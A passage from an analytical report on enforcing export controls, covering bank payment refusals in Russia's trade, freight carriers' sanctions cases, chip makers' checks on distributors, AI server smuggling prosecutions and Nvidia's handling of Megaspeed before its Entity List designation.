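Much of that trade had no Western seller who could refuse it. In *Why Europe Must Develop Extraterritorial Sanctions*, Hilgenstock (2025) uses Russian customs records to attribute 59.7 percent of Russia's 2023 imports of high-priority goods to Chinese producers. Another 24.9 percent came from companies that were based in the sanctioning countries but made the goods elsewhere. A bank that needed access to dollars could refuse to process payments for any of these sales.

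Banks reacted before the Treasury had penalised any of them. Zhejiang Chouzhou Commercial Bank, which had handled much of Russian importers' business, stopped serving Russia and Belarus. Newsweek, citing the Russian newspaper Izvestia, reported that three of China's four largest banks refused payments from sanctioned Russian banks, though they apparently still dealt with other Russian banks. Chinese banks also began asking buyers and sellers for extensive documents about the goods, according to BOFIT (2024), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. The threat of penalties therefore made some banks look at information they had previously ignored.

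By July, Chinese banks were returning about 80 percent of Russian customers' yuan transfers, according to a report in the business daily Kommersant cited in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Some 80% of Russian payments to China returned amid increasing Western pressure* (2024). Banks could hold a transfer for weeks, then reject it without explanation. Turkish banks also delayed or refused payments. In late August, banks in the United Arab Emirates rejected payments for Chinese electronics when the end customer was Russian, according to OSW's *Russia’s weak spot* (2024), a commentary from a Warsaw research centre.

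Trade fell much less than the payment figures suggest. Russia's imports from Turkey and Kazakhstan dropped by a third in the first quarter of 2024, according to an analysis by The Bell in bne IntelliNews' *US “strangulation” sanctions on banks causing rising panic in Russia’s CBR*. OSW puts the fall in both countries' exports to Russia over the first seven months at about 20 percent. China matters more because it supplied about 40 percent of Russia's imports. Compared with a year earlier, its exports to Russia were down by more than 10 percent in March and April but up by 10 percent in August. Russia's total imports fell by about 8 percent over the first eight months.

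Importers found other ways to pay. They opened subsidiaries with foreign bank accounts, hired intermediaries with no formal link to Russia, and used cash, cryptocurrency and gold. Small Chinese banks near the border took over some of the business that the large ones had dropped. These banks had few links to global finance, so the threat of losing access to the American financial system deterred them less.

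The order's main achievement may be the higher cost to Russia. Between 2021 and 2024 the price of export-controlled Chinese goods rose by 87 percent for Russian buyers and by 9 percent for buyers elsewhere, according to a BOFIT study summarised in The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). A Russian factory with a fixed budget could therefore buy little more than half as much as before. But this period began before the invasion, so an unknown part of the increase came from export controls that preceded the order. The trade also continued, with China selling Russia $1.9 billion of high-priority goods in the first half of 2025, according to SCEEUS's *Despite falling oil and car shipments dragging down headline trade figures*. Hilgenstock, who wants Europe to adopt similar measures, still counts the order among the most effective steps taken against Russia.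 That seems fair if the aim was to make weapons more expensive, but not if it was to cut off the supply of parts.

### How much lawful business the banks refused

The order was aimed at military supply and at first covered about 1,200 names, according to the financial blogger Koning (2024). Banks could still serve everyone else. Yet OSW reports that importers of cars, clothing and Indian steel had some of the worst payment problems, and that many Chinese banks treated all yuan from the Russian financial system as tainted, at least for a while. Some Turkish payments for Russian energy also failed, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US sanctions hit Turkish-Russian trade*.

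Nobody seems to have measured how much of what the banks refused was lawful. Kommersant's 80 percent figure is for returned transfers, some of which were presumably for forbidden goods, and importers could retry a returned payment through an intermediary. Since China's total exports to Russia hardly changed, most of the lawful trade with China probably continued, but with delays and at higher prices.

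Small importers had more trouble with payments than large ones. The Moscow Times' *Delays and Rising Costs Hamper Russia-China Trade in August* (2024) reports that Russian oil and grain exporters told Reuters they had no trouble getting paid, while small companies and sellers of consumer goods struggled. The refusal rule predicts this pattern, because a bank's fees from a clothing importer don't cover the cost of studying its invoices. But the same article lists Chinese technology exporters among the businesses that had less trouble. Political backing may explain some of this, since bankers said that payments in "priority areas" still went through smoothly.

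### FedEx and the unopened parcel

In May 2019, shortly after BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, Huawei complained that FedEx had sent two parcels from Japan to the United States instead of to Huawei's offices in China. It said that FedEx had also tried to divert two parcels from Vietnam, and that all four contained only documents. FedEx apologised for what it called a routing error. In June it apologised again, after returning a Huawei phone that a magazine's British office had posted to its American one. If FedEx made these errors because it was trying to comply with the listing, it was overcomplying, since the listing did not, for example, forbid one journalist to send another a phone.

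FedEx sued the Commerce Department that month, arguing that it could not know what was in its parcels. But it had earlier settled a case with BIS for $500,000, after BIS charged it in 2017 with 53 violations over shipments of aircraft parts and equipment to a French company and a Pakistani nuclear institute. Both had been on the Entity List for years. BIS alleged that FedEx's software raised an alert only when the recipient's name exactly matched the full name on the list, even if the address was the same. FedEx could have stopped those shipments by matching the labels better, without opening any parcels.

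The trial judge thought it reasonable to hold carriers to a high standard because they are "repeat players" with the knowledge and scale to deal with the rules, according to Steptoe's *Shipping carrier sent packing as court rejects challenge*. FedEx appealed and lost in July 2022. Judge Millett (2022), in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce, et al*, reasoned that Congress had required wilfulness for criminal penalties but had mentioned no state of mind for civil ones. In 1993, the same court had upheld strict liability for "causing" a violation, and courts defer to the government on national security.

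The court did not find that FedEx could inspect its parcels. Congress has exempted export controls from the usual court review of agency decisions, so FedEx had to show that the department had plainly exceeded its powers. Millett, quoting an earlier case, compared such a challenge to a "Hail Mary pass". In 2024 the same appeals court held, in a case about Amazon's handling of other sellers' plant and animal products, that civil aiding and abetting generally requires conscious and culpable participation (Justia, *Amazon Services LLC v. AGRI*, 2024). That decision leaves the export rule in place but makes it look more unusual.

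In practice the department considers fault when it sets the penalty. Under its regulations, isolated violations committed in good faith or through simple carelessness may often end with a warning letter or no action. A carrier that checks names and addresses properly therefore has some protection, but no guarantee, if a stranger mislabels a crate of servers.

### Toll's invoices

A customer can easily remove the little information a bank sees about a shipment, as the case of Toll Holdings, an Australian freight company, shows. Between 2013 and 2019, Toll made or received 2,958 payments through the American financial system that were connected with shipments involving North Korea, Iran or Syria, or with listed companies such as Iran's Mahan Air. It paid $6.13 million to settle the case, according to OFAC (2022).

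In May 2015 one of Toll's banks noticed a dollar payment involving Syria and restricted a subsidiary's account. An employee in Toll's treasury office, worried about a large transfer that was due, told colleagues in the United Arab Emirates and South Korea to leave the names of sanctioned countries off invoices. Toll's ordinary billing also made forbidden shipments hard to spot, because one payment might cover many shipments, only some of them forbidden.

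The bank went on to demand documents before it would process transfers, and in June 2016 it threatened to drop Toll as a customer. Toll then decided to give up all business with countries under US sanctions. It kept its account partly by assuring the bank that it took no part in forbidden transactions, but some of these continued. In February 2017 Toll disabled the codes for ports and cities in those countries in its freight software, so that staff could no longer book the shipments. Only 105 of the 2,958 payments came after that. The monthly average fell from about 58 to about four, though the June 2016 decision may account for some of the drop.

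Toll's bank could threaten the whole company, though it had seen just one suspicious payment. Toll knew where every shipment was going and could stop nearly all of the forbidden ones once it chose to use that information.

Fracht, a freight forwarder based in Houston, agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.61 million for hiring a Venezuelan airline whose property Americans had to freeze. OFAC (2025) attributes the error to staff who did not follow the company's own procedures. As in the earlier freight case, the company could have checked the relevant fact without having to recognise a controlled chip.

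### Four checks of the same name

Suppose that the server maker, the distributor, the bank and the carrier each screen the buyer's name, and that each misses 5 percent of listed names. If their errors were independent, all four would miss the same listed buyer only once in 160,000 cases. They may use the same software, so the true rate is probably higher. Repeated screening still helps to catch listed buyers, but all four firms will miss Larch because its name is not on the list.

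Banks and carriers add more when they check something else. A carrier can compare delivery addresses, which would expose a front company that had changed its name but kept the same warehouse. It can also refuse to serve whole destinations, as Toll eventually did. A bank can demand the documents behind a payment, and if it depends on dollars, the United States can make it refuse sales that involve no American supplier. These measures do little to stop a company with a clean record in a permitted country from accepting delivery at the stated address and moving the servers later.

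The government could make export licences easier for banks and carriers to verify. A bank can follow an application's status online if it has the number, but BIS does not confirm to third parties that a licence exists, so the bank has to ask its customer for a copy, which a smuggler can forge. If banks and carriers could check a licence number against the consignee and the quantity of goods, they would catch the forgery without knowing anything about chips. They would still have nothing to check when the seller says that no licence is needed.

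## How well do chip makers and distributors check their buyers?

A chip maker knows which of its products need an export licence, something banks and carriers usually cannot tell, but it is less likely to know who ends up with them. Most data-centre chips go first to companies that build them into servers, and many of those servers then pass through distributors and resellers. Each seller deals mainly with the next buyer, so the chip maker knows less about who has its chips after each sale.

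Descriptions of the goods also become less detailed. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a Commerce Department agent's sworn statement, describes a logistics company that stored Nvidia chips for an alleged smuggling network. The company's orders typically gave only the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets.

A supplier can try to track later sales through its contract with a distributor, which can forbid unlawful resale and let the supplier inspect the distributor's records. The supplier can also ask for an end-user statement, in which the customer names the final user, says where the equipment will run and promises to obey the export rules. The statement gives the supplier facts to check, and a false one can help prosecutors later, but smugglers will sign it too. An audit is more demanding because it tests whether the distributor checks its customers and sells to the buyers it reports.

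Serial numbers help mainly after investigators find a chip where it should not be. Its maker may then be able to look up when it shipped the chip and to which distributor. The number does not show where the chip is today, so somebody has to visit the data centre to check, unless the chip can report its own location, as some engineers propose.

### Red flags for AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) adds 11 red flags to the general ones. The table applies five of them to Larch Compute, the invented front company, and to an honest start-up of the same age. One red flag has two rows because it covers both the location of the buyer's parent and the delivery address.

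| Red flag | Larch | Honest start-up |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer received no advanced chips before October 2022 | Yes | Yes |
| The buyer has little or no presence online | Possibly | Possibly |
| The supplier cannot tell where the buyer's ultimate parent is based | Yes, unless Larch lies convincingly | Not if it answers |
| The delivery or installation address is unknown | No | No |
| The buyer shares an address with a listed party | No | No |
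| The data centre cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space | No | No |

The first red flag applies to every company founded since October 2022, when the United States first restricted these chips. That includes many AI start-ups, so a supplier that refused all of them would be overcomplying. Other red flags are more informative, such as a large order for a residential address, or a "final user" whose address is a law office or a shipping company.

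BIS also recommends seven checks, mainly for new customers. They include looking at when the customer was incorporated and who owns it, and getting written confirmation from the data centre that it can run the servers. BIS advises extra scrutiny of data centres with at least 10 megawatts of power for such servers. At 10 kilowatts each, Larch's 500 servers would need only 5 megawatts, so the order alone would not reach that threshold.

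Most of these checks rely on information from the customer or the data centre. BIS considers a site visit by the supplier or an independent certified auditor a best practice. Such a visit is the check most likely to expose Larch, but only if it happens after the servers have left.

### Four chip makers whose parts reached Russia

The most detailed public study of chip makers' checks covers ordinary semiconductors, which investigators keep finding in Russian missiles and drones. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examines AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments. Over a year, the staff read thousands of pages of records from the companies and BIS, and obtained figures for the companies' exports from 2021 to 2023 to Russia and ten other places linked with diversion.

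The four companies' combined exports to Kazakhstan were more than 550 times as high in 2023 as in 2021, and those to Armenia were nearly 12 times as high. Exports to Kazakhstan must have been very small in 2021, but local demand is still an unlikely explanation for the growth.

In early 2024 BIS gave the companies customs data and asked them to compare it with their sales records. All four found buyers that might be diverting chips to Russia. They could have looked sooner, because in June 2023 the KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research centre, had published a report based on similar data. Several banks asked the institute about the data, but no chip maker did.

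The staff also asked how the companies audited themselves and their distributors, and how they answered tracing requests. Most of these requests come from Conflict Armament Research, a group that examines captured weapons and asks manufacturers where they sent particular parts.

| Company | Audits of its own export controls | Audits of distributors' export controls | Answers to tracing requests |
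|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | No routine annual audit | Yes, but not every distributor each year | After three to four months |
| Analog Devices | Parts of the programme every quarter | Yes, but not every distributor each year | None by March 2024 |
| Intel | Several audits a year, of unclear scope | Not routinely | After one to 14 months |
| Texas Instruments | One stand-alone review of some processes | Not routinely | None by July 2024 |

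AMD said it had not audited its compliance department since Russia's invasion of Ukraine because it had not identified any specific problems there, but an audit is one way to find such problems. Texas Instruments had received more than 100 tracing requests. In July 2023 it also received a tip, with photographs, that a customer of its largest distributor was sending chips to Russia. The company investigated and blocked the customer, but did not audit the distributor.

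Texas Instruments told Fortune (2024) that any shipments of its chips to Russia are "illicit and unauthorized" and that it acts on evidence of diversion. Analog Devices told the subcommittee that it had contacted the tracing group in July 2024, after learning that the US government trusted the group, and that it would audit all its distributors every year from fiscal 2025. All four companies said their direct customers were not the main source of the problem, which is probably true but makes the distributors' checks more important.

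The staff judged the companies largely against BIS's recommendations, many of which are not legal duties. The study therefore shows that the companies could have done more, but not how many chips they would have stopped by doing so. The closest evidence on that question comes from Analog Devices, which set up a team to look for suspicious resales and blocked $66 million of sales in fiscal 2023. Nobody has reported how many of those buyers were supplying Russia, so some of the blocked sales may have been lawful.

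AI servers should be easier to control than these parts, because they are expensive and bulky and far fewer companies buy them. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, and pointed out that one of Nvidia's systems weighs nearly two tons.

### Operation Gatekeeper

Two American prosecutions have since produced guilty pleas. In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Justice Department said Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *DOJ: 2 men detained over scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips to China*. The department announced the pleas in December, along with charges against two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, and the seizure of more than $50 million in chips. It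 called the investigation Operation Gatekeeper.

The charges against Gong and Yuan are not convictions. According to the complaint against Yuan, the network bought chips through intermediaries and falsely named customers in the United States or in places such as Thailand as the final users. One Houston company bought at least $60 million worth of chips from a single American technology company, partly with money from companies in China. This may have looked like an ordinary domestic sale to the seller, but a bank that saw the incoming payments would have had more reason to ask questions. Agents found some of the chips in a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025, after receiving information about them.

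On the day of the announcement, President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, one of the chips involved. Since January 2026 BIS has reviewed licence applications for it case by case. Exporting one without a licence is still illegal.

### The Super Micro cases

A larger case involves Super Micro, a Californian server maker. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and director; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors allege that the three sold servers to a Southeast Asian company that posed as the final user and passed them on to China.

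*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) puts the total value of the servers that the Southeast Asian company bought from about 2024 at $2.5 billion. The indictment alleges that more than $510 million worth of these servers were sold to it and diverted to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Some press reports treat the whole $2.5 billion as diverted, but the $510 million is the more specific allegation.

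The manufacturer's own compliance team apparently noticed that something was wrong, because it put shipments on hold and began audits as the customer's orders grew. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang got the holds removed, that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and that false leases made it look as if the customer had enough data-centre space. Non-working replicas allegedly took the place of servers that had already gone to China. If this is true, the scheme defeated the checks that BIS's guidance relies on most, including the site visit.

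The customer also became one of Super Micro's largest buyers in 2024 and brought in $99.7 million in one quarter, according to ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA*, a Russian report on the case. A compliance officer who holds up orders that large needs protection from the managers who depend on those sales.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four conspiracy counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Of the other two defendants, Liaw has pleaded not guilty and faces trial on 2 November, according to Tom's Hardware, and Chang had not appeared in court when Sun entered his plea. Super Micro is not a defendant. It said in August that an independent review had found that its current senior management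 did not know of the alleged scheme (UA.News, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*, citing the Taipei Times).

In August 2026 Taiwan also indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees, for allegedly helping to forge documents that hid illegal server exports to China. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) quotes this from Ars Technica. Super Micro says its cooperation with the Taiwanese authorities led to the seizure of 50 servers, which it had sold to an authorised reseller and which buyers then obtained by fraud. Because the reseller was authorised, the sale would have passed any check of Super Micro's direct customer.

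### Bosch and the reach of American law

A supplier can know who its customer is and still break export rules. Between September 2020 and September 2024, the German company Bosch sold sensors and automotive software worth $72.4 million to Huawei and its affiliates. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019. The sensors have everyday uses, such as in smartphones, and Bosch made the goods outside the United States. But the foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to some foreign goods that depend on American technology, and BIS had amended that rule for Huawei about four weeks before the violations began.

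The facts suggest that Bosch made an error of legal judgement, although the settlement notice in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* does not explain what went wrong. Better name-matching software could not have corrected the error, because somebody had to work out whether an American rule covered a sensor made abroad, and check again when the rule changed.

Bosch reported the violations itself and agreed in June 2026 to a penalty of $36.2 million, half the value of the goods. Four months earlier, Applied Materials, an American chip-equipment maker, had agreed to pay about $252 million for sending equipment through South Korea to a listed Chinese company. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows. The difference gives companies a strong reason to report mistakes they discover.

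### What share of diversion do the checks catch?

Nvidia says that its due diligence has led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers, and that diversion is "a recipe for failure" because the company does not service or support diverted systems. Lack of support is a real disadvantage for a buyer running thousands of complicated machines, but it evidently does not deter every buyer. Chip makers also argue that they cannot be held responsible for sales they did not make. Texas Instruments, AMD and Intel made this argument when they asked a Texas court to dismiss a lawsuit by Ukrainian victims of Russian airstrikes, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026).

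One case that Gerut describes suggests that the industry's checks can work. Prosecutors allege that three men tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, using false end-user certificates from Thailand, and that a supplier's compliance controls stopped the sale. They say a second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed. These remain allegations, but they suggest that a supplier can recognise a false buyer even when the paperwork appears to be in order.

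Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren argue in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that reporting available at the time contradicted Huang's claim that there was no evidence of diversion. They add that if Nvidia could not detect diversion through Southeast Asia, it is unlikely to control how customers in China use its chips. But the indictment describes people inside a server maker deceiving that company's own auditors, and a supplier one step further up the chain would have had even less chance of noticing.

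Prosecutions cannot show what share of diversion the checks catch, because they leave out undetected smuggling and most of the orders that suppliers quietly refused. They also come late, because most investigations take years.

Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China are very uncertain. Grunewald and Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. Suppose that suppliers and police together stopped 5,000 chips that year. That would be a third of the total if 10,000 others got through, but about 3 percent if 140,000 did.

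The senators cite a Financial Times estimate that China obtained at least $1 billion worth of advanced AI processors in 2025, in the three months after Washington tightened its controls. The Super Micro indictment alleges $510 million in sales to a single customer over about three weeks of the same year. If that is correct, this customer alone accounted for about half the newspaper's minimum, so the true total may have been well above $1 billion.

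Random inspections would give a better answer. If inspectors picked 200 delivered servers at random and could not find ten of them, the best estimate would be that 5 percent of all delivered servers were missing, with a plausible range of roughly 2 to 9 percent. The inspectors would have to choose the servers themselves, give little warning and switch the machines on.

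## What happened when Nvidia blocked Megaspeed before the government listed it?

In June 2025 Nvidia decided to stop selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that no government had listed. The United States added Megaspeed to the Entity List 17 months later. In between, more than $800 million worth of hardware containing Nvidia chips reached one of Megaspeed's subsidiaries. American authorities are still investigating the company, and most of the detail comes from journalists who have seen trade records and internal documents.

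### A large new customer

7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors, created Megaspeed in 2023 as an offshore unit in Singapore. In 2024 Megaspeed committed to buying $2 billion worth of Nvidia processors over the following year, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Cotton (2025) put its purchases at nearly 2 percent of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales. Bloomberg later used trade records to put the purchases at about $4.6 billion, a figure cited in NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

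In spring 2025, four Nvidia executives told Gregory Allen, then a researcher at CSIS, that the company checked where buyers were incorporated, who backed them and whether they had Chinese owners. Allen's account appears in *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Business Times. Such a check should have revealed Megaspeed's origin, but a company that has separated from its Chinese founder may no longer have any Chinese shareholders. In October 2025, Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China.

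The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024. That September a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes, according to an Arabic summary of earlier New York Times reporting, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*. The unopened boxes suggested that someone might ship the equipment elsewhere after the visit. Officials suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but lacked conclusive evidence. They passed their concerns to Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia, so Nvidia seems to have had a warning months before it acted.

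In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month. The Commerce and Justice departments gave these dates in a joint statement in November 2026 but, as The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out, did not explain why Nvidia blocked the company. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

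### What arrived after the block

Nvidia disclosed the block only in November 2026, so outsiders had little chance to check whether it was working. Cotton's letter of October 2025 repeated a report that Megaspeed had stopped ordering from Nvidia over the summer. The next month, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips into Malaysia, worth about $787 million, according to Malaysian trade records obtained by Bloomberg and summarised in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026).

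The New York Times found a similar total in shipping records. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm on its own block* reports that the shipments went to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026. The two figures probably cover many of the same machines, so adding them would likely count those machines twice.

Some accounts, such as Gupta's *Nvidia shipped over $800 million in AI hardware to blacklisted partner*, describe Nvidia as the shipper. The published details show where the hardware went, but not who sold it. Nvidia told The Wall Street Journal that it had banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed, apart from parts and replacement components that Commerce later allowed. It has not explained how the servers reached Megaspeed.

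Nvidia's block may not have covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, has asked whether it applied to two of them, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had not addressed this. If Nvidia's system contained only the parent company's name, an order from Speedmatrix would not have triggered an alert.

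Alternatively, the block may have stopped Nvidia's own sales but not those of the companies that build its chips into servers. A server maker unaware of the block could have bought chips normally and sold them to Megaspeed inside its machines. Nvidia evidently had trouble tracking such sales. Bloomberg found that Nvidia, in figures it gave US officials, undercounted the chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners by 50,000. Nvidia also told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

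People at Nvidia may also have known about the sales and let them continue. The New York Times concluded that Nvidia had at times flouted its own block list. In July 2025, a month after the block, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a dinner with Megaspeed in Beijing on his schedule, though nobody has established whether it took place. In mid-November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and that the answer was no. Nvidia may have asked before June and then gone further than the law required, but its statement was an odd way to describe a customer it had already blocked. Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia cloud partner in November 2026.

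These explanations call for different remedies. Nvidia could have fixed an incomplete list of names by tracing the company's subsidiaries. To stop sales by server makers, it would have had to tell them about the block and make compliance a condition of supply. Neither measure would have helped much if managers were willing to override the block. Nvidia also had only about three dozen trade-compliance staff among its 42,000 employees.

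Selling to Megaspeed despite Nvidia's block was not in itself illegal. According to MeriTalk, BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for Malaysia and four other countries only on 19 November 2026. Before then, a sale to Megaspeed in Malaysia could still have been illegal if, for example, the seller knew the chips would go on to China.

### A supplier related to a listed company

Aivres Systems, a Californian manufacturer with ownership ties to Inspur, one of China's largest server makers, sold servers to Megaspeed. The US government put Inspur on the Entity List in March 2023. Aivres, which had also used the Inspur name, then changed its name. Space Daily's *US imposes trade restrictions on dozens of entities with eye on China* reports that BIS listed several more Inspur subsidiaries in March 2025. Aivres was not among the companies listed.

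Under the "legally distinct" standard, Inspur's listing did not cover Aivres, a separately incorporated relative. The suspended Affiliates Rule would not have covered Aivres either, whatever Inspur's stake, because that rule applies only to foreign companies and Aivres was an American manufacturer. A supplier that looked up "Aivres" would have found no listing.

Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion worth of chips to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, according to CBS News findings reported in Tom's Hardware's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*. The chips went to two companies in Malaysia, one of them Megaspeed. Kommersant's *CBS*, citing The New York Times, puts exports of computers with Blackwell chips at about $3 billion and names the other recipient as Aolani. It is unclear how the total was divided between the two buyers.

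Aivres may have supplied some of the hardware that arrived after Nvidia's block. It continued exporting throughout those months, and Megaspeed's internal records include an $804 million order for GB300 equipment from an Inspur-linked supplier. That amount is close to the total in the shipping records. But Reuters, which reviewed the internal records, could not establish which of the recorded deals went ahead, and nobody has shown that the later shipments filled this order.

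In late November 2026, Nvidia's website still described Aivres as an "elite" partner. A few days later, Nvidia said it was completing its due diligence on Aivres and had no plans to sell to it, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. This was more than three and a half years after Inspur's listing.

### Renting chips and moving them

Megaspeed could have served Chinese customers without sending them hardware, because a Chinese company can rent a server in Malaysia and use it over the internet. American rules did not fully cover this until a new rule on remote access in November 2026, but moving the server to China without a licence was already illegal.

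Megaspeed's internal records mostly concern computing capacity in Southeast Asia. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion in total. That figure includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals, so it does not measure completed sales. One regular customer was Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. In March 2025 Megaspeed recorded refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion under a computing agreement that runs to March 2028.

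Reuters found no evidence in the records that hardware had reached China. The records also do not show who used the computing power or whether Chinese firms used it remotely. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export controls. Jensen Huang told House members on 1 December 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

There is some reason for suspicion beyond the unopened boxes. Bloomberg found Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed. The hardware included a rack made by Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that would not name the original buyer. But Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted the equipment, according to UA.News' *Nvidia Blackwell systems installed at Shanghai data center*. As of 2 December 2026, American authorities had not announced any charges against Megaspeed.

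On 30 November Nvidia promised to hire a chief compliance officer. It also said foreign buyers of its chips would have to run software that reports the location of their AI servers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. If the software is hard to defeat, it could reveal that a rack has been moved from Malaysia to Shanghai, but not that a company in Shanghai is renting a rack that is still in Malaysia.

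### Why Commerce took 17 months longer

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the Treasury, State and War departments and the US Trade Representative had agreed for months that Megaspeed belonged on the Entity List. "But Commerce has the pen," he added (Townhall, *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist*, 2026).

The formal procedure makes the delay harder to understand. According to a 2024 Federal Register notice, a committee adds companies by majority vote. Its members come from Commerce, State, Defense (now War), Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The departments that Bessent named would have had three of the five votes if the Treasury took part, but only two of four, short of a majority, if it did not. The Trade Representative has no vote. Commerce chairs the committee, so it may never have called a vote, but no published account settles this.

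The two departments' joint statement did not explain the delay. RedState, citing The New York Times, says the Justice Department asked Commerce's agents to pause their work. Megaspeed had known about the inquiry since the interview in June 2025, which makes avoiding alerting a suspect a less likely reason for the pause. Trade diplomacy may have mattered more. Reuters reported in June 2026 that Washington was holding back more than 100 proposed listings to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

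Nvidia also had access to senior officials during the inquiry. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, called the head of BIS in late summer 2025 to ask about the bureau's role in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced how Commerce handled the case. Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the delay, but President Trump has backed Lutnick, according to Gulf News' *Commerce Department adds Singapore firm and six others to entity list*.

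### What the public listing changed

On 23 November 2026 BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, citing a "significant risk" that they could divert advanced computing products. The listing requires a licence for all covered items, with a presumption of denial, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

| | Nvidia's block | Entity List addition |
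|---|---|---|
| Who knew of it | Not the public, until November 2026 | Anyone who read the list |
| Whom it bound | Nvidia's staff; its reach over partners is unclear | Anyone supplying covered items to the seven companies |
| Penalty for ignoring it | None in law for breaking the block itself | Fines, or prosecution if the violation is wilful |
| How to contest it | Complain to Nvidia | Petition the committee, which must agree unanimously to a removal |

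The public list named Speedmatrix, so a supplier no longer had to discover that it belonged to Megaspeed. It also named MSFusion, which shares a director with Megaspeed and a registered address with two of Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliates. MSFusion denies any "equity relationship" with Megaspeed and is owned by a Cayman Islands holding company, according to The Standard's *Megaspeed*. An ownership test might therefore have failed to link it to Megaspeed.

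Firms outside the chip trade could also act on the public list. Malaysia advised its data centres to cut their links with the listed companies, which it could hardly have done based on a secret decision by Nvidia.

Blocking Megaspeed could still have legal consequences for Nvidia, because a company that has blocked a customer during a government inquiry will find it hard to argue that it saw no red flags. A server maker that had not heard of the block would have an easier defence. If Nvidia had announced its decision in June 2025, other suppliers would have had to take notice, but an innocent company could have lost its whole business with no official way to clear its name.

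McGuire doubts that the listing itself achieves much, because most of Nvidia's processors are made in Taiwan and BIS left out Footnote 4, a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. BIS replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* largely supports BIS, because a separate worldwide rule already covers such chips. Leaving out Footnote 4 may matter for less powerful chips. Advanced chips already needed a licence under the rule that took effect four days earlier, so for them the listing mainly adds a presumption of denial.

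Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" and says Apex never diverted restricted chips. A single department on the committee can block any petition to remove Apex from the list.

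## Can cloud providers and data centres know whom they serve?

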